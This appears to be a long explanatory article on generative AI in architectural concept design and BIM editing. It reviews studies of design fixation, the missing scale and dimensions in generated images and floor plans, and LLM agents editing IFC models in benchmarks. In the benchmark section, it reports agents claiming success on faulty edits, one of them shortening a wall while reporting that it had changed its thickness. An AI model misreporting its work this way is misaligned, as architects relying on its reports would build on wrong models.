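The comparison with Red Dot is lopsided because it sets ten novices in a half-hour session against a large collection of contest entries. Nearly all the novices also pasted ChatGPT's text into Midjourney unchanged. Most of the 96 pictures showed a chair at 45 degrees and only two showed one from the front, which could by itself increase the similarity the software measured between the shapes. A group designing chairs without AI would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers decided against one because people can't draw photorealistic chairs in half an hour.

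It still helps to check whether generated options differ only on the surface. An architect who writes three different prompts for a library may get the same box, with the same plan, in timber, brick and copper.

### A laboratory building, with DALL-E or ArchDaily

The experiment closest to an architect's own work took place at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in spring 2024. In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues gave 36 students 30 minutes to design a research laboratory near the campus, using only wooden blocks and a drawing tablet. The students then had another 30 minutes to revise their designs, during which half searched ArchDaily, a website of real buildings, and half generated images with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT.

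Four professors and four senior students rated every drawing from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.82 to 2.90 in the DALL-E group and fell from 2.92 to 2.79 in the ArchDaily group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups of students also reported similar workloads.

Their general creative self-efficacy, or belief in their own creativity, did change. The survey measured it with statements such as "I have a good imagination". The average fell from 3.80 to 3.57 in the DALL-E group and rose from 3.54 to 3.74 in the ArchDaily group. The estimated effect is about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from just below zero to more than one standard deviation.

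The researchers also divided the students at the median of their first-round ratings. Among the lower-rated half, whom they call novices, those who used DALL-E scored higher after revision than those who used ArchDaily. They call this result exploratory, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The judges agreed so little in the first round that only about 16% of the variation in the average ratings reflected consistent differences between drawings, so the division into novices and experienced students was partly random. The researchers also ran the same test on four outcomes, which would give a nearly one in five chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent.

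Other limits apply to the whole experiment. Many of the participants were not architecture students, and DALL-E 3 is now an old image generator. The judges rated clarity, detail and visual communication, so a clear drawing of a badly designed laboratory could have scored well.

A second experiment at the same university also found a loss of confidence. In *Generative AI and Extended Reality in Collaborative Architectural Design Education*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 27 second-year architectural engineering students in seven teams. Four teams generated images, turned them into 3D models and inspected them in virtual-reality headsets, while three followed the usual course. Students' confidence in their design ability fell from 7.6 to 6.1 in the teams that used these tools and rose from 7.0 to 7.2 in the others. A panel found no significant difference between the two groups' presentations.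 The headsets caused motion sickness and confusion, so the generated images may not have caused the drop in confidence.

The students' confidence may have fallen because they compared their sketches with polished renderings and came to undervalue their own ideas. An architect who undervalues their own ideas will find it harder to reject the software's. But some of the students may have lost confidence because they discovered how much they didn't know about the tools.

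### Where generated images helped

*The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type* (Ge and Hou, 2025, Cambridge University Press) reports the most favourable results. Ge and Hou asked 84 environmental design students how an exhibition could suggest a vast army with only one terracotta warrior and one horse. Half used ChatGPT-4o to turn text into images, and half used Midjourney to make new images from existing ones. In each half, some students received photographs of the statues for reference and others abstract paintings based on them. Eight experts scored the ideas from 1 to 7.

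| Average score for initial ideas | Text to image | Image to image |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Number of ideas | 3.92 | 2.74 |
| Range of ideas | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Practicality | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Repetition of AI features | 3.84 | 3.00 |

The text-to-image group did better on every measure except the last, where its higher score means more copying. It kept its advantage when the students refined one idea into a finished proposal. Someone who mainly wants a good proposal could reasonably accept some copying.

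No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show that either tool is better than working without one. It also compared two different products, and ChatGPT's ability to discuss a problem and suggest ideas in words may have helped more than the switch from pictures to text. The combination of higher originality and more repetition is a concern for architects' control, because the experts may have been crediting the students with ideas that came from ChatGPT.

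Abstract reference pictures similarly raised originality, but they also raised repetition from 3.10 to 3.72. Repetition measured how closely students copied the AI images, not the reference pictures, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to use less detailed pictures. Students who got less guidance from an abstract painting may have relied more on the images the software generated from it.

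Software can also help architects start a design without drawing a building. *Navigating Design Space in the Creative Process* (Pestriakova, Schubert and Petzold, eCAADe 2025) presents a method that simplifies existing floor plans into schemas, which are diagrams showing only main rooms, supporting rooms and the routes between them. Six master's students designed kindergartens and houses, working sometimes from nine detailed plans and sometimes from three schemas. They said the schemas gave them a clearer starting point and more freedom to try unfamiliar layouts.

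The researchers then trained software on 400 plans to produce the schemas automatically. Three practising architects who saw the tool said it did what they already do by hand when they have time. The method leaves the architect to design the building, so it is more promising for control than another tool that produces finished pictures. But the claim that it reduces fixation is based on interviews, questionnaires and recordings of six people, and the researchers did not score fixation. The students also had three schemas to look at instead of nine plans, so part of the benefit may have come from having less to read.

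Generated images can also give a team something to argue about. In the headset experiment, one student described showing teammates a window in a generated image, being told it looked stupid, and then discussing it with them. If the student had only told them about the window, each teammate would have imagined a different one.

Experience may affect whether designers question an image or accept it. *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a discussion paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew for the UK's Design Council, describes a comparison of novice and experienced designers published in *Frontiers in Computer Science*. According to the paper, the experienced designers used AI selectively, more for refinement than for first ideas, and one discarded a lot of the output as "overly ornate". Novices were readier to accept the output early on, which the paper links to automation bias, the tendency to give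 a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. This is compatible with the tentative gain for novices at Worcester, since a beginner may get a clearer drawing from the software but be less able to tell what is wrong with it.

### A working order for the concept stage

The findings suggest a sequence that an architect could follow in an afternoon. None of these studies tested the whole sequence.

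| Step | At the library | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | List four to six requirements that a design could fail | Inferred from Song's account of students forgetting their priorities |
| Sketch alone | Draw three arrangements with no pictures on screen | Partly tested: unaided participants copied least in the experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, but no study compared sketching first with prompting first |
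| Generate different directions | Make a few rough images of each arrangement | Partly tested: partial photographs reduced fixation in earlier research, and schemas seemed to help Pestriakova and colleagues' students; rough AI images not tested in these studies |
| Score them against the criteria | Mark each one "meets", "fails" or "can't tell" | Not tested in these studies |
| Record why one was kept | Write a few sentences, including why the others lost | Not tested in these studies |

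The criteria are for judging the images and make poor prompts. Participants who typed words from the chatbot brief often got a robot much like the example, and a prompt like "welcoming library with a reading room for sixty" will probably produce the obvious library. Good criteria are specific, such as that a librarian at the desk can see the children's corner, that the afternoon sun stays off the reading tables, and that someone getting off the bus can see the entrance.

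Sketching before using the generator is a form of commit-first review, in which people record their own answer before seeing the tool's so that they can compare the two. Suppose an architect draws a courtyard, a long bar beside the street and a compact two-storey block. She gives the generator each sketch separately and asks for an image that looks like a cardboard model or a charcoal drawing rather than a photograph taken at dusk. If all three images include a glazed gable that she never drew, she knows the generator added it.

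Drawing first should also make the prompts easier to write. Some students in the headset experiment didn't know what to ask for at the start because they had no idea what their building should look like. An architect who is completely stuck might still do better to look at some pictures first, and these experiments don't rule that out.

The scores are more useful for starting a discussion than for adding up, since the judges at Worcester barely agreed even with a written scoring guide. If two people in the office disagree about whether the courtyard meets a criterion, the picture may not show enough to settle the question. "Can't tell" will be a common mark because an image has no reliable dimensions. Even a beautiful picture that gets this mark three times needs a plan before anyone shows it to the council.

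The record can be short. The architect might write that she kept the bar because the desk overlooks both the entrance and the children's corner, and dropped the courtyard because it took up too much of the site. If the council later buys the plot next door, she will know that the courtyard is worth reconsidering. Mississippi's board accepts similar records as proof of original design.

Current tools can make the sequence hard to follow. In the headset experiment, Xiao and colleagues found that students wanted components they could edit and results they could reproduce. One imagined an AI that would modify the blocks in the team's existing model instead of inventing an unrelated form. Without such control, an architect who likes everything about an image except the roof may have to generate a new image, and the entrance may move too. Inpainting, which regenerates only a selected part of a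 picture, partly solves this problem, but it can't turn the roof into an object she can adjust later.

### Zaha Hadid Architects' selection

Zaha Hadid Architects, a large London practice, takes only about 10 to 15% of its AI output forward to 3D modelling, according to Ramalingam and colleagues, who cite a Dezeen article from April 2023. The architects define the brief, set the constraints, judge the images and develop the chosen ones with conventional modelling methods.

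The discussion paper presents this as a case of humans leading the software, and the division of work resembles the sequence above. The low percentage is weaker evidence that humans led, because generating an image takes seconds and any office can make 200 and discard 170. If all 200 have the same curved roof, the architects have rejected many pictures without considering another kind of roof.

The studio's prompts also include the name "Zaha Hadid", which steers the generator towards the studio's existing style. This may be a deliberate choice to stay with what the studio does well. Another office that uses the name because the images look impressive is adopting a different studio's design habits.

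The firm has also reported productivity gains of up to 50% in mid-stage design, and two or three times as many high-quality proposals for competitions. These self-reported figures mostly measure speed and volume. The reasons for rejecting the other 170 images would be better evidence of how much control its architects have.

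## Turning a generated image or floor plan into a building

After the architect chooses an image of the library, someone still has to work out the length, height and thickness of everything in it. Because of how image generators work, the image file doesn't contain these measurements.

### From noise to pixels

In *Shaping Architecture with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Yiannoudes (2025) explains that a diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise that is gradually added to pictures during training.

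For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.7 and a random noise value of −0.5. At one stage of the damage, the training program adds 0.6 of the pixel to 0.8 of the noise, which gives 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02. The network receives the 0.02, the surrounding pixels, the stage of damage and the picture's caption, and predicts the noise. If it predicts −0.5, it recovers the original brightness exactly, because (0.02 + 0.40) ÷ 0.6 = 0.7. If it predicts −0.35, it gets 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

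To make a picture from pure noise, the generator often repeats this guess a few dozen times. A second network turns the prompt into numbers. At each step, many generators make one guess with those numbers and one without, then exaggerate the difference. If the guesses for a pixel are 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a guidance setting of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end. Some newer generators work differently, but they still return pixels.

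*Evidence-gated multimodal parsing and vectorization of architectural floor plans* (2026) describes a pipeline in which OpenAI's gpt-image-2 returned images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Such an image holds about 3.1 million numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. None of them gives the thickness of a wall or the load on a column. The network may have learned something about depth and gravity from its examples, since most of the buildings it draws look as if they would stand up. But training corrected its predictions of noise and never tested whether a column reached the ground. The image also leaves the library's back wall undefined, because no pixel shows it.

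The prompt also doesn't reliably control the shapes. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) gave five image generators 30 short prompts for architectural styles and elements, and collected four images for each prompt. Two architectural historians marked every image right or wrong based on its proportions, ornament, structural plausibility and historical authenticity. On average 42% were right, ranging from 32% for Microsoft Image Generator to 52% for Google's Imagen 3, though the differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant.

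The generators got the Corinthian capital, the leafy top of a classical column, right 95% of the time. They got the plainer Doric and Ionic capitals right 5% of the time, often because they added Corinthian features. Several also gave International Style buildings too many floors, apparently while imitating Le Corbusier's two-storey Villa Savoye.

The researchers made these images in January 2025 with one-line prompts, so 42% is a poor estimate of what an architect would get from a current generator and a good sketch. The extra decoration is more worrying than the average. A historian can check a Doric capital against a textbook drawing and reject it if it has leaves, but no such drawing exists for a new library, so an extra column in the image is harder to notice.

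### One picture, two doorways

An image also has no scale. In the simplest description of a camera, an object's width in the picture is x = fX ÷ Z. Here X is its real width, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length, which converts the result into pixels. With f at 1,000 pixels, two doorways that face the camera come out like this:

| Real width | Distance | Width in the picture |
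|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 10 m | 1,000 × 1.0 ÷ 10 = 100 pixels |
| 0.8 m | 8 m | 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 100 pixels |

The same applies to everything else in the scene. If the whole library, the people in it and the distance to the camera all shrink by a fifth, the picture doesn't change.

The difference matters to someone in a wheelchair. The U.S. Access Board's *Americans with Disabilities Act Accessibility Standards* require a clear width of at least 32 inches (815 mm), measured on a swinging door from the face of the door, open at 90 degrees, to the stop on the other side. If the widths in the table are clear widths, the first doorway meets this minimum and the second is 15 mm too narrow. At 8 metres, 15 mm is less than two pixels, so even someone who knew the distance would struggle to check the door from the picture. The minimum rises to 36 inches (915 mm) where the opening is more than 24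 inches (610 mm) deep, so a clear width of 850 mm is enough in an ordinary wall but too narrow in a very thick one. A view from straight ahead shows almost nothing of the wall's depth.

In a photograph of a real building, an object of known size can give the scale. A course of standard British brick is 75 mm high including the mortar, so a door as tall as 28 courses is 2.1 metres high. In a generated image, counting the bricks may give a door height of 2.1 metres while scaling from the person in the doorway gives 2.6. There is no building to measure, so someone has to choose a height, and either the bricks or the person will then be the wrong size.

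### Floor plans in pixels and in coordinates

A generated floor plan may lack a real-world scale, though it seems closer to a building than a rendering does because builders work from plans. Many plan generators were trained on RPLAN, a collection of about 80,000 Asian apartment plans stored as images of 256 by 256 pixels. *ResPlan* (Abouagour and Garyfallidis, 2025) lists RPLAN as having no metric scale, so anyone who wants dimensions in metres has to supply the scale.

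*Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (Shao, 2026) treats each RPLAN pixel as about 70 mm wide. House-GAN++, a plan generator from 2021, uses a coarser grid with cells of about 281 mm. A doorway on that grid can be two cells wide (563 mm) or three (844 mm), but no width in between. The library's 200 mm staircase wall is thinner than a single cell.

A vector plan records corners as coordinates instead of storing the plan as a grid of coloured pixels. *Unified Vector Floorplan Generation via Markup Representation* (Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2026) introduces a format in which each room is a polygon with a type, such as "kitchen", and each interior door is a line segment stored with the numbers of the two rooms it connects. Software can use this to calculate areas and trace the route from the front door to any room. The architect can also keep some rooms, delete others and have the generator fill the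 gap, which is much harder with a pixel plan.

The corners in this format still sit on a grid of 256 by 256 positions, and there is no field for wall thickness, ceiling height or windows. Researchers often remove wall thickness because lines are easier to work with. *GSDiff* (2024), for example, thinned the walls in its training plans to one pixel. Other software traces existing pixel plans into coordinates. *FloorplanVLM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 92.52% overlap with the true external walls, but tracing can't recover measurements missing from the pixel plan.

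Even a plan in metres may have an uncertain scale. Abouagour and Garyfallidis worked out the scale of their 17,000 plans from the floor areas in property listings. If a listed area is 10% too large, every length in the plan comes out about 5% too long. An 800 mm door would then measure 839 mm and appear to meet the American rule.

*Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lara, Milios and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector generator that gives the user more control over size. The user lists the rooms, their areas and their connections, and a language model returns coordinates in metres. Training rewarded correct connections and total area, but gave no reward if rooms overlapped. The researchers generated ten plans for each request and kept the one with the least overlap. Individual rooms still missed the requested area by 10 to 12% on average,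 and 13% of the eight-room plans had some overlap, usually tiny. If the library's reading room for sixty came out 10% too small, it would lose six places.

Forty volunteers with no design experience found these plans about as realistic as real ones. The paper calls them "CAD-ready", meaning that computer-aided design (CAD) programs can use the geometry, but warns that the method does not model or verify circulation, escape routes, accessibility, daylight, structure or compliance with building codes. An architect who reads only the "CAD-ready" claim may wrongly assume that the design is sound.

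Shao, of the architecture firm SOM, tested four older generators with checks taken from a proprietary layout program. One check compares each room's short side with its long side. Shao set the limits for each type of room so that the check would reject 5% of real apartments in RPLAN. It rejected 33.7% of the House-GAN++ plans that the checker could read, and the gap hardly changed after corrections for the coarse grid.

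HouseDiffusion, a 2023 generator that produces coordinates, usually failed before reaching this check. In about 70% of its plans, the rooms didn't fit together to fill the outline, and in 63% two rooms overlapped, typically by 1.35 square metres. GSDiff's plans mostly failed at a test for whether walls meet at right angles, but 20% of real Swiss apartments also failed there, so failing it is weak evidence of bad design.

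A room that fails Shao's checks isn't necessarily unusable. The proportion check also rejected a real Swiss kitchen, 1.30 metres wide and 4.57 metres long, that is presumably in use. The audit is more useful as a warning about the benchmark researchers usually quote, which measures whether a plan has the requested connections between rooms. For House-GAN and House-GAN++, this score barely predicted which plans would pass Shao's checks. Shao couldn't find sample plans from Lara and colleagues' newer generator to test, and reports no results on the clear width of doors.

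### What the plan leaves out above and below

The plan depends on the section, which is a drawing of the building cut through vertically. If the library's floors are 3.6 metres apart and each step rises 150 mm, the staircase needs 24 risers and 23 treads. At 280 mm a tread, it is 6.44 metres long, not counting landings. If the services engineer then needs more room for ducts and the storey height increases to 4.2 metres, the staircase needs 28 risers and 27 treads, which makes it 7.56 metres long. A plan generator with no storey height can't check whether either staircase fits.

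The same ducts have to cross walls. The wall around the staircase must hold back fire, so it can't stop at a suspended ceiling with open space above. Anyone who runs a duct through the wall has to seal the gap and may need to fit a damper that closes in a fire. The plan shows the wall as the same line whether or not anyone has worked out these details.

Another omission is the load path, the route by which the building's weight reaches the ground. A generator might produce a ground floor with a large open reading room and a first floor with a heavy wall above the middle of the room. Each plan works alone, but together they need a deep beam or a column among the reading tables. A structural engineer has to size the beam or column before the architect can say whether the room still works.

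Coordinates give the architect a much better starting point than pixels, but they don't settle any of this. *DPLAN* (2026) similarly notes, in its comparison of earlier plan generators, that vector output helps but architectural constraints often still need validation.

### 3D tools in late 2026

Yiannoudes reviewed 42 academic studies of deep learning in architectural design and sorted them by final output. Seventeen produced pixel images. Another 19 produced meshes (surfaces made of small polygons), voxels (3D pixels) or diagrams of room connections. Only six produced geometry an architect could edit in CAD or BIM software. These six generally needed custom programming, while the tools anyone could use mostly made pictures.

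The review covers academic work up to early 2025 and leaves out industry reports, so it can't show which tools an office could buy in late 2026. "2D-only" still fairly describes image generators, but no longer the whole field.

*Visual-to-Executable Procedural Reconstruction of Buildings* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a photograph of a building into a short program that draws its façade in 3D. An architect can change one window in the program and every repeat of it changes too. The software drafts the arrangement of floors and openings, draws the result, compares the drawing with the photograph and corrects the draft. After two rounds, it counted the storeys correctly on 86% of façades, the windows on 80% of floors and the doors on 81%. 99% of the programs ran without failing, so a program that runs can still have the wrong number of storeys.

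The method recovers only the façades visible to the camera and attaches them to a plain rectangular box. In the paper's sample program, both sides repeat the front, and the back is a blank wall. If an architect gave it the library image, it would produce a complete building that she could rotate on screen, but three of the four sides would come from a simple rule.

Several other tools start from more information. *Pano2BIM* (2026) makes a BIM of an existing building from its floor plan and one 360-degree image. *Any2Building* (2026) can work from an overhead image, scattered points measured on the building, or both. When these tools make a mistake, someone can measure the building, which isn't possible with a library that exists only in a picture. *PlanCraft* (2026) turns a rough plan of a home into a furnished 3D scene. It also exports the plan for editing in CAD and imports the edited version,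 so the architect can correct a wall without starting again.

World models generate a place that the user can move through. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates each frame as the user moves and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. World Labs' Marble, released later that year, can export its scenes as 3D files. Either could show the council the back of the library, but the software would invent that view, and even the architect might not have seen it before.

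Commercial products also vary. Yiannoudes found in 2025 that many AI features in the main design programs produced only images or gave other assistance. Archicad's AI Visualizer, for example, makes pictures from simple volumes, sketches and prompts. Site-planning products such as TestFit and Autodesk Forma work with real dimensions and can pass geometry to Revit. Neither Yiannoudes nor Shao tested those two, so an office should run its own trial. It could enter the site and brief of a building it has finished, then measure ten things in the result that were hard to get right in the real building.

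### A surface that looks right

A mesh can look like a library but be a shell with no thickness. If the shell is 20 metres long and 10 metres wide, each floor appears to have 200 square metres. External walls 0.4 metres thick would leave 19.2 by 9.2 metres inside, or about 177 square metres. The 23 square metres lost could be an entire meeting room. A buildable model needs wall thicknesses, as well as separate walls, floors and openings that the team can measure and change.

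Tests of 3D generators often measure appearance. In the evaluation of *ProxyBuild* (2026), which makes 3D buildings from text, 20 volunteers looked at ten sets of models and rated their "structural plausibility" by eye from 1 to 10. This is a reasonable way to test whether a building would look convincing in a game, but an engineer would need to know the materials, spans and ground conditions before judging whether it was physically sound.

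CAD software can hold exact, editable solids, but producing them from a single image is hard. *CADForge* (2026), which presents a system for this task, reports that methods designed for text often miss important shapes and relations between parts when they work from an image, and that most earlier image-based methods learned from fairly simple models. An editable solid makes a wrong thickness easy to correct, but somebody still has to know that it is wrong.

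### Redrawing the library

Before anyone traces the chosen image, the architect can go through a print of it with the council and the engineers. They mark what everyone has agreed to keep, what the image only suggests and what it leaves open, and put a name beside each item. For the library, the list might begin like this:

| Item | What the image does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance on the street, two storeys, pitched roof | Fixes it, once the council has agreed | The architect proposes and the council accepts; the planning authority can refuse |
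| Length of the front and width of the windows | Suggests | Architect, from the site survey and the brief |
| Timber | Suggests, without showing whether it is structure or cladding | Architect, with the structural engineer; the council accepts the cost |
| Columns and depth of the roof | Suggests | The structural engineer sizes them; the architect resolves clashes with the design |
| Sides and back | Leaves open | Architect |
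| Wall thickness | Leaves open | Architect, using the engineers' requirements for structure and insulation |
| Storey height and staircase | Leaves open | Architect, after the services engineer has set the space for ducts |
| Fire-resisting walls and doors | Leaves open | Architect, with a fire engineer if the project has one; building control checks them |

The redrawing starts with a measurement from outside the image. Suppose the survey gives the site a usable frontage of 20 metres. The image shows eight equal window bays, and judging by a person standing beside one, each is about 3.5 metres wide, so together they would take 28 metres. The architect can narrow the bays to 2.5 metres, which keeps all eight and the rhythm that the council liked, or she can keep the big windows and fit only five bays, which take 17.5 metres. If she simply scales the image to fit the site, she chooses the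 narrower bays, perhaps without noticing the alternative.

She then draws the plan and section together, so that if a taller storey needs a longer staircase, she can make room for it before other rooms take up the space. The engineers add their sizes. Once there is a rough 3D model, she renders it from near the original picture's viewpoint and overlays the two images. Where they differ, she either changes the model or writes down why the original picture was wrong.

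Finally, she shows the council the new view and withdraws the old image. She can use a generator to add trees and evening light to the new view, but she should then check the result against the model, because the generator may also have moved a window.

This is more work than tracing, and for a house extension a few notes on the print may be enough. The work is quicker if the image came from the architect's own sketch.

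### When the client brings the picture

Clients sometimes make an image before the architect has drawn anything. In *What AI means for creative authorship in architecture*, Bates writes that clients can now arrive with a realistic picture of a building that nobody could build, but welcomes these pictures because they show early what the client wants. Bates is a director at Chaos, which sells visualisation software, and so has an interest in architects responding with better pictures of their own, but the point about early preferences is sensible.

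In *Empowering Clients*, Schneider, Sinem and Stockhammer (2024) asked three architects and two students to design a house or hotel with DALL-E 3, then interviewed them. One participant asked for a barn structurally connected to the house, but DALL-E 3 only closed the barn door. Some participants feared that clients would design at home and come to architects only to have the design checked, leaving architects to carry out someone else's design.

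Clients have always brought in photographs from magazines. Unlike a generated image, a photograph of a real building is evidence that somebody built it, so the architect can find out what it cost and how the roof works. For this reason, one of the students in the study wanted architects to distinguish photographs from generated images. The simplest way is to ask the client where each picture came from.

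If a councillor brings in a generated image of the library, the architect can ask what the councillor likes about it and what the prompt was. A wish such as "somewhere teenagers would want to sit" is more useful than the curved glass wall the generator supplied, and it can be added to the criteria for judging other designs. The architect should also say at this first meeting that the image has no dimensions or price, because the council will find the glass wall harder to give up after admiring it for a month.

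Clients can also use AI to criticise the architect's proposals. Schneider and colleagues conclude that AI feedback tends to push unusual designs towards standard solutions. This claim comes mainly from one of their five participants, who said that AI treated deliberate departures from convention as problems to correct. Another noticed that it often repeated criticisms the user had already made, though all five thought the feedback could be useful. The evidence is thin and the tool is now old, but the pattern is plausible for a system that learned from a large number of ordinary buildings.

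Suppose the architect puts the library's children's corner beside the entrance so that parents with prams don't have to cross the reading room, although it will be noisy there. The council uploads the plan to a chatbot, which recommends moving the children to a quieter place at the back. The advice is reasonable and would make the library more like other libraries. If the architect wrote down her reason when she chose the position, the council can weigh easier access for prams against the noise. Without that note, she has to defend an odd-looking plan against a list of confidently worded improvements, and may give in even though her choice was right.

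## Letting a language model edit the building model

Once the architect has redrawn the library as a building information model (BIM), she can change it by typing instructions to an agent. The BIM also stores the links between walls, openings and windows, so an agent can break a link while the building still looks right on screen.

### Moving one window

Suppose an architect clicks on a window in the reading room and types "move this window half a metre to the right". In the published tests, an agent writes a short Python program that looks up information in the building file using IfcOpenShell, a free library for reading and editing IFC files. It runs the program, reads the output and writes another program. It doesn't read the whole file, which can be very long.

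The agent has to look up several things before it can change anything. It finds the window by its identifier, then follows links from the window to the opening it fills and from the opening to the wall. It should also check the file's units, because adding 0.5 to a coordinate moves the window half a metre if the file uses metres but half a millimetre if it uses millimetres. And it has to decide what "right" means, since right as seen from the reading room is left from the street. Then it changes a coordinate and saves a new version of the building model.

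When an agent moves a window, the result depends on which coordinate it changes. A well-made file gives the window's position relative to its opening, so moving the opening half a metre also moves the window, and the software cuts the hole in the new place when it next draws the wall. If the agent moves only the window, the hole stays where it was and the window sits partly in solid wall. If it changes both positions by half a metre, the window moves a whole metre.

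Bigger edits involve more links. To put the window in a different wall, the agent must remove the opening's link to the old wall and create one to the new wall. Moving a wall usually takes its openings along. But as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models*, the outline of the adjacent room and the ends of the adjoining walls have their own geometry, so the agent has to edit each separately.

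*BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which agents used the same method with opposite results. Asked to move a door's opening by half a metre, GPT-5.4 Pro changed the opening's coordinate from 2.5 to 3.0. The door moved with it, and the edit got full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to move a window and its opening one metre in the y direction. It spent five rounds inspecting the file, added 1 to the opening's y coordinate, checked that the window was still attached and reported the operation complete. It scored zero because the window wasn't where it should have been.

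This is probably because IFC files usually give an opening's position relative to its wall, so the y coordinate can mean the direction through the wall, whichever way the wall faces. If so, the agent left the window a metre outside its wall with every link intact.

### Scoring an edit that looks right

These runs come from a benchmark of 324 tasks in which an agent creates, changes or deletes walls, floor slabs, rooms, doors, windows and columns. Half the tasks use small test scenes, and half use realistic buildings that average about 600 elements. For each task, the researchers made a correct version of the edited building model by hand. The scoring program compares only what changed, because the hundreds of untouched elements would otherwise make every edit look nearly perfect.

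The score is the average of three measures, each from 0 to 1:

- Geometry = exp(−5 × distance ÷ diagonal). The distance is how far the surfaces of the edited objects typically are from the correct ones, and the diagonal is that of a box around both.
- Semantics gives half its marks for the right type of object, such as a window, and half for the right properties.
- Topology = 0.3 × node F1 + 0.7 × relation F1. The nodes are the edited elements and the relations are the links between them. F1 is high only if the agent made most of the required changes and few others.

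Suppose the architect asks an agent to move the reading-room window to a different wall. The window is 1.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres high. The agent edits the right elements, but it typically places the window's surfaces 40 mm (2% of the window's diagonal) from where they should be. It also loses half of the window's properties and doesn't update any of the links.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
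|---|---|---|
| Geometry | exp(−5 × 0.02) | 0.905 |
| Semantics | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Topology | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 | 0.30 |
| Average | (0.905 + 0.75 + 0.30) ÷ 3 | 0.65 |

The window looks right, but nothing joins it to its new wall. If someone later moves that wall, the window may stay behind.

A poor edit can still score 0.65 or higher, and one published run scored higher with a worse result. GPT-5.4 Pro was asked to make a wall 0.24 metres thick. It reported success and said the dimension it had changed was previously 4.45 metres. That was almost certainly the wall's length, so the agent had shortened the wall to 0.24 metres. The edit scored 0.38 for geometry, but the links were still correct, which raised the average to 0.70.

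### How seven models did, and then six

Nithyanantham and colleagues therefore also counted the tasks that each language model fully solved, meaning it scored at least 98% on all three measures.

| Model | Average score | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 49.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43.2% | 2.2% |
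| GPT-5.4 Mini | 39.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.5% | 0.9% |

All seven models did best on geometry. Their geometry scores varied about as widely as possible, so most edits must have been either nearly right or almost entirely wrong. Larger buildings were not much harder than small scenes, probably because the agents searched the files with code. The 20-round limit was a bigger problem than building size for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached it on 46% of the tasks.

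The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. Each task has only one correct file, so an agent can lose marks for a different edit that an architect would accept. The scoring of deletions may also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the scoring program and fitted it to the published scores. For deletions, the best fit gave zero for semantics whenever the agent had removed the object, which is the reverse of the published rule. If the original program works that way, none of the 108 deletion tasks could count as fully solved. Even then, the 11 tasks Qwen solved would be only 5% of the other 216.

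Largely the same team wrote a second benchmark, *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 single-step tasks. Of these, 55 only require providing information, and the rest are divided equally between creating, changing and deleting something. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 50.2%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 all scored between 30% and 32%, GPT-5 Mini scored 25% and GPT-4.1 scored 24%. Tasks with several checks give partial credit, so Opus didn't necessarily complete half the tasks.

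Some of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. One task was to identify the door people would perceive as the entrance. GPT-5.4 searched the doors for a helpful keyword, found none and chose the first door in the list, which happened to be right. An architect who tried that question once would have concluded that the agent understood entrances.

Opus scored 81% on creating objects but only 19% on deleting them, while the much weaker GPT-5 Mini scored 43% on deletions. A common fault was deleting a door but leaving its opening. This can be correct, because IFC allows an opening without a door, and an architect who says "delete this door" may want an open doorway. Unless she specifies, the agent has to guess, and both benchmarks discouraged it from asking. That makes the tests repeatable, but in an office it is more useful for the agent to ask than to guess, even if it guesses well.

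The BIBIMBAP checks can also miss properties that are lost when an agent "changes" a door by deleting it and making a new one. If an agent did this to the library's staircase door, the fire rating could disappear.

### Newer models and better tools

Newer results are higher. Zhang and colleagues gave several language models 28 ready-made functions for edits such as moving an object or lengthening a wall. They also trained two small open models on about 19,000 successful edits by a larger model, Kimi K3. They then trained them further on invented buildings, rewarding an edit only if it passed four automatic checks.

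| System | BIBIMBAP | BIM-Edit | The researchers' own 1,990 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | Not tested | 88.0% |
| Larger trained model | 63.8% | 56.9% (rebuilt scorer) | 91.8% |
| The same model before training | 52.7% | 35.3% (rebuilt scorer) | 59.4% |

Before training, this open model scored slightly higher on BIBIMBAP than Claude Opus 4.6 had in the original tests, which suggests that the ready-made functions helped. An office may therefore gain as much from better tools as from a better language model.

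The tasks in the last column come from 13 real projects that the trained models had never seen, and an edit passes only if it meets every requirement. But training and testing used the same task templates, so the agent had practised the same kinds of instruction. The agent's much lower BIM-Edit score comes partly from a different scoring method and partly, no doubt, from less familiar tasks. Even at a pass rate of 91.8%, if the architect asked for 200 such edits to the library, she could expect about 16 to be faulty.

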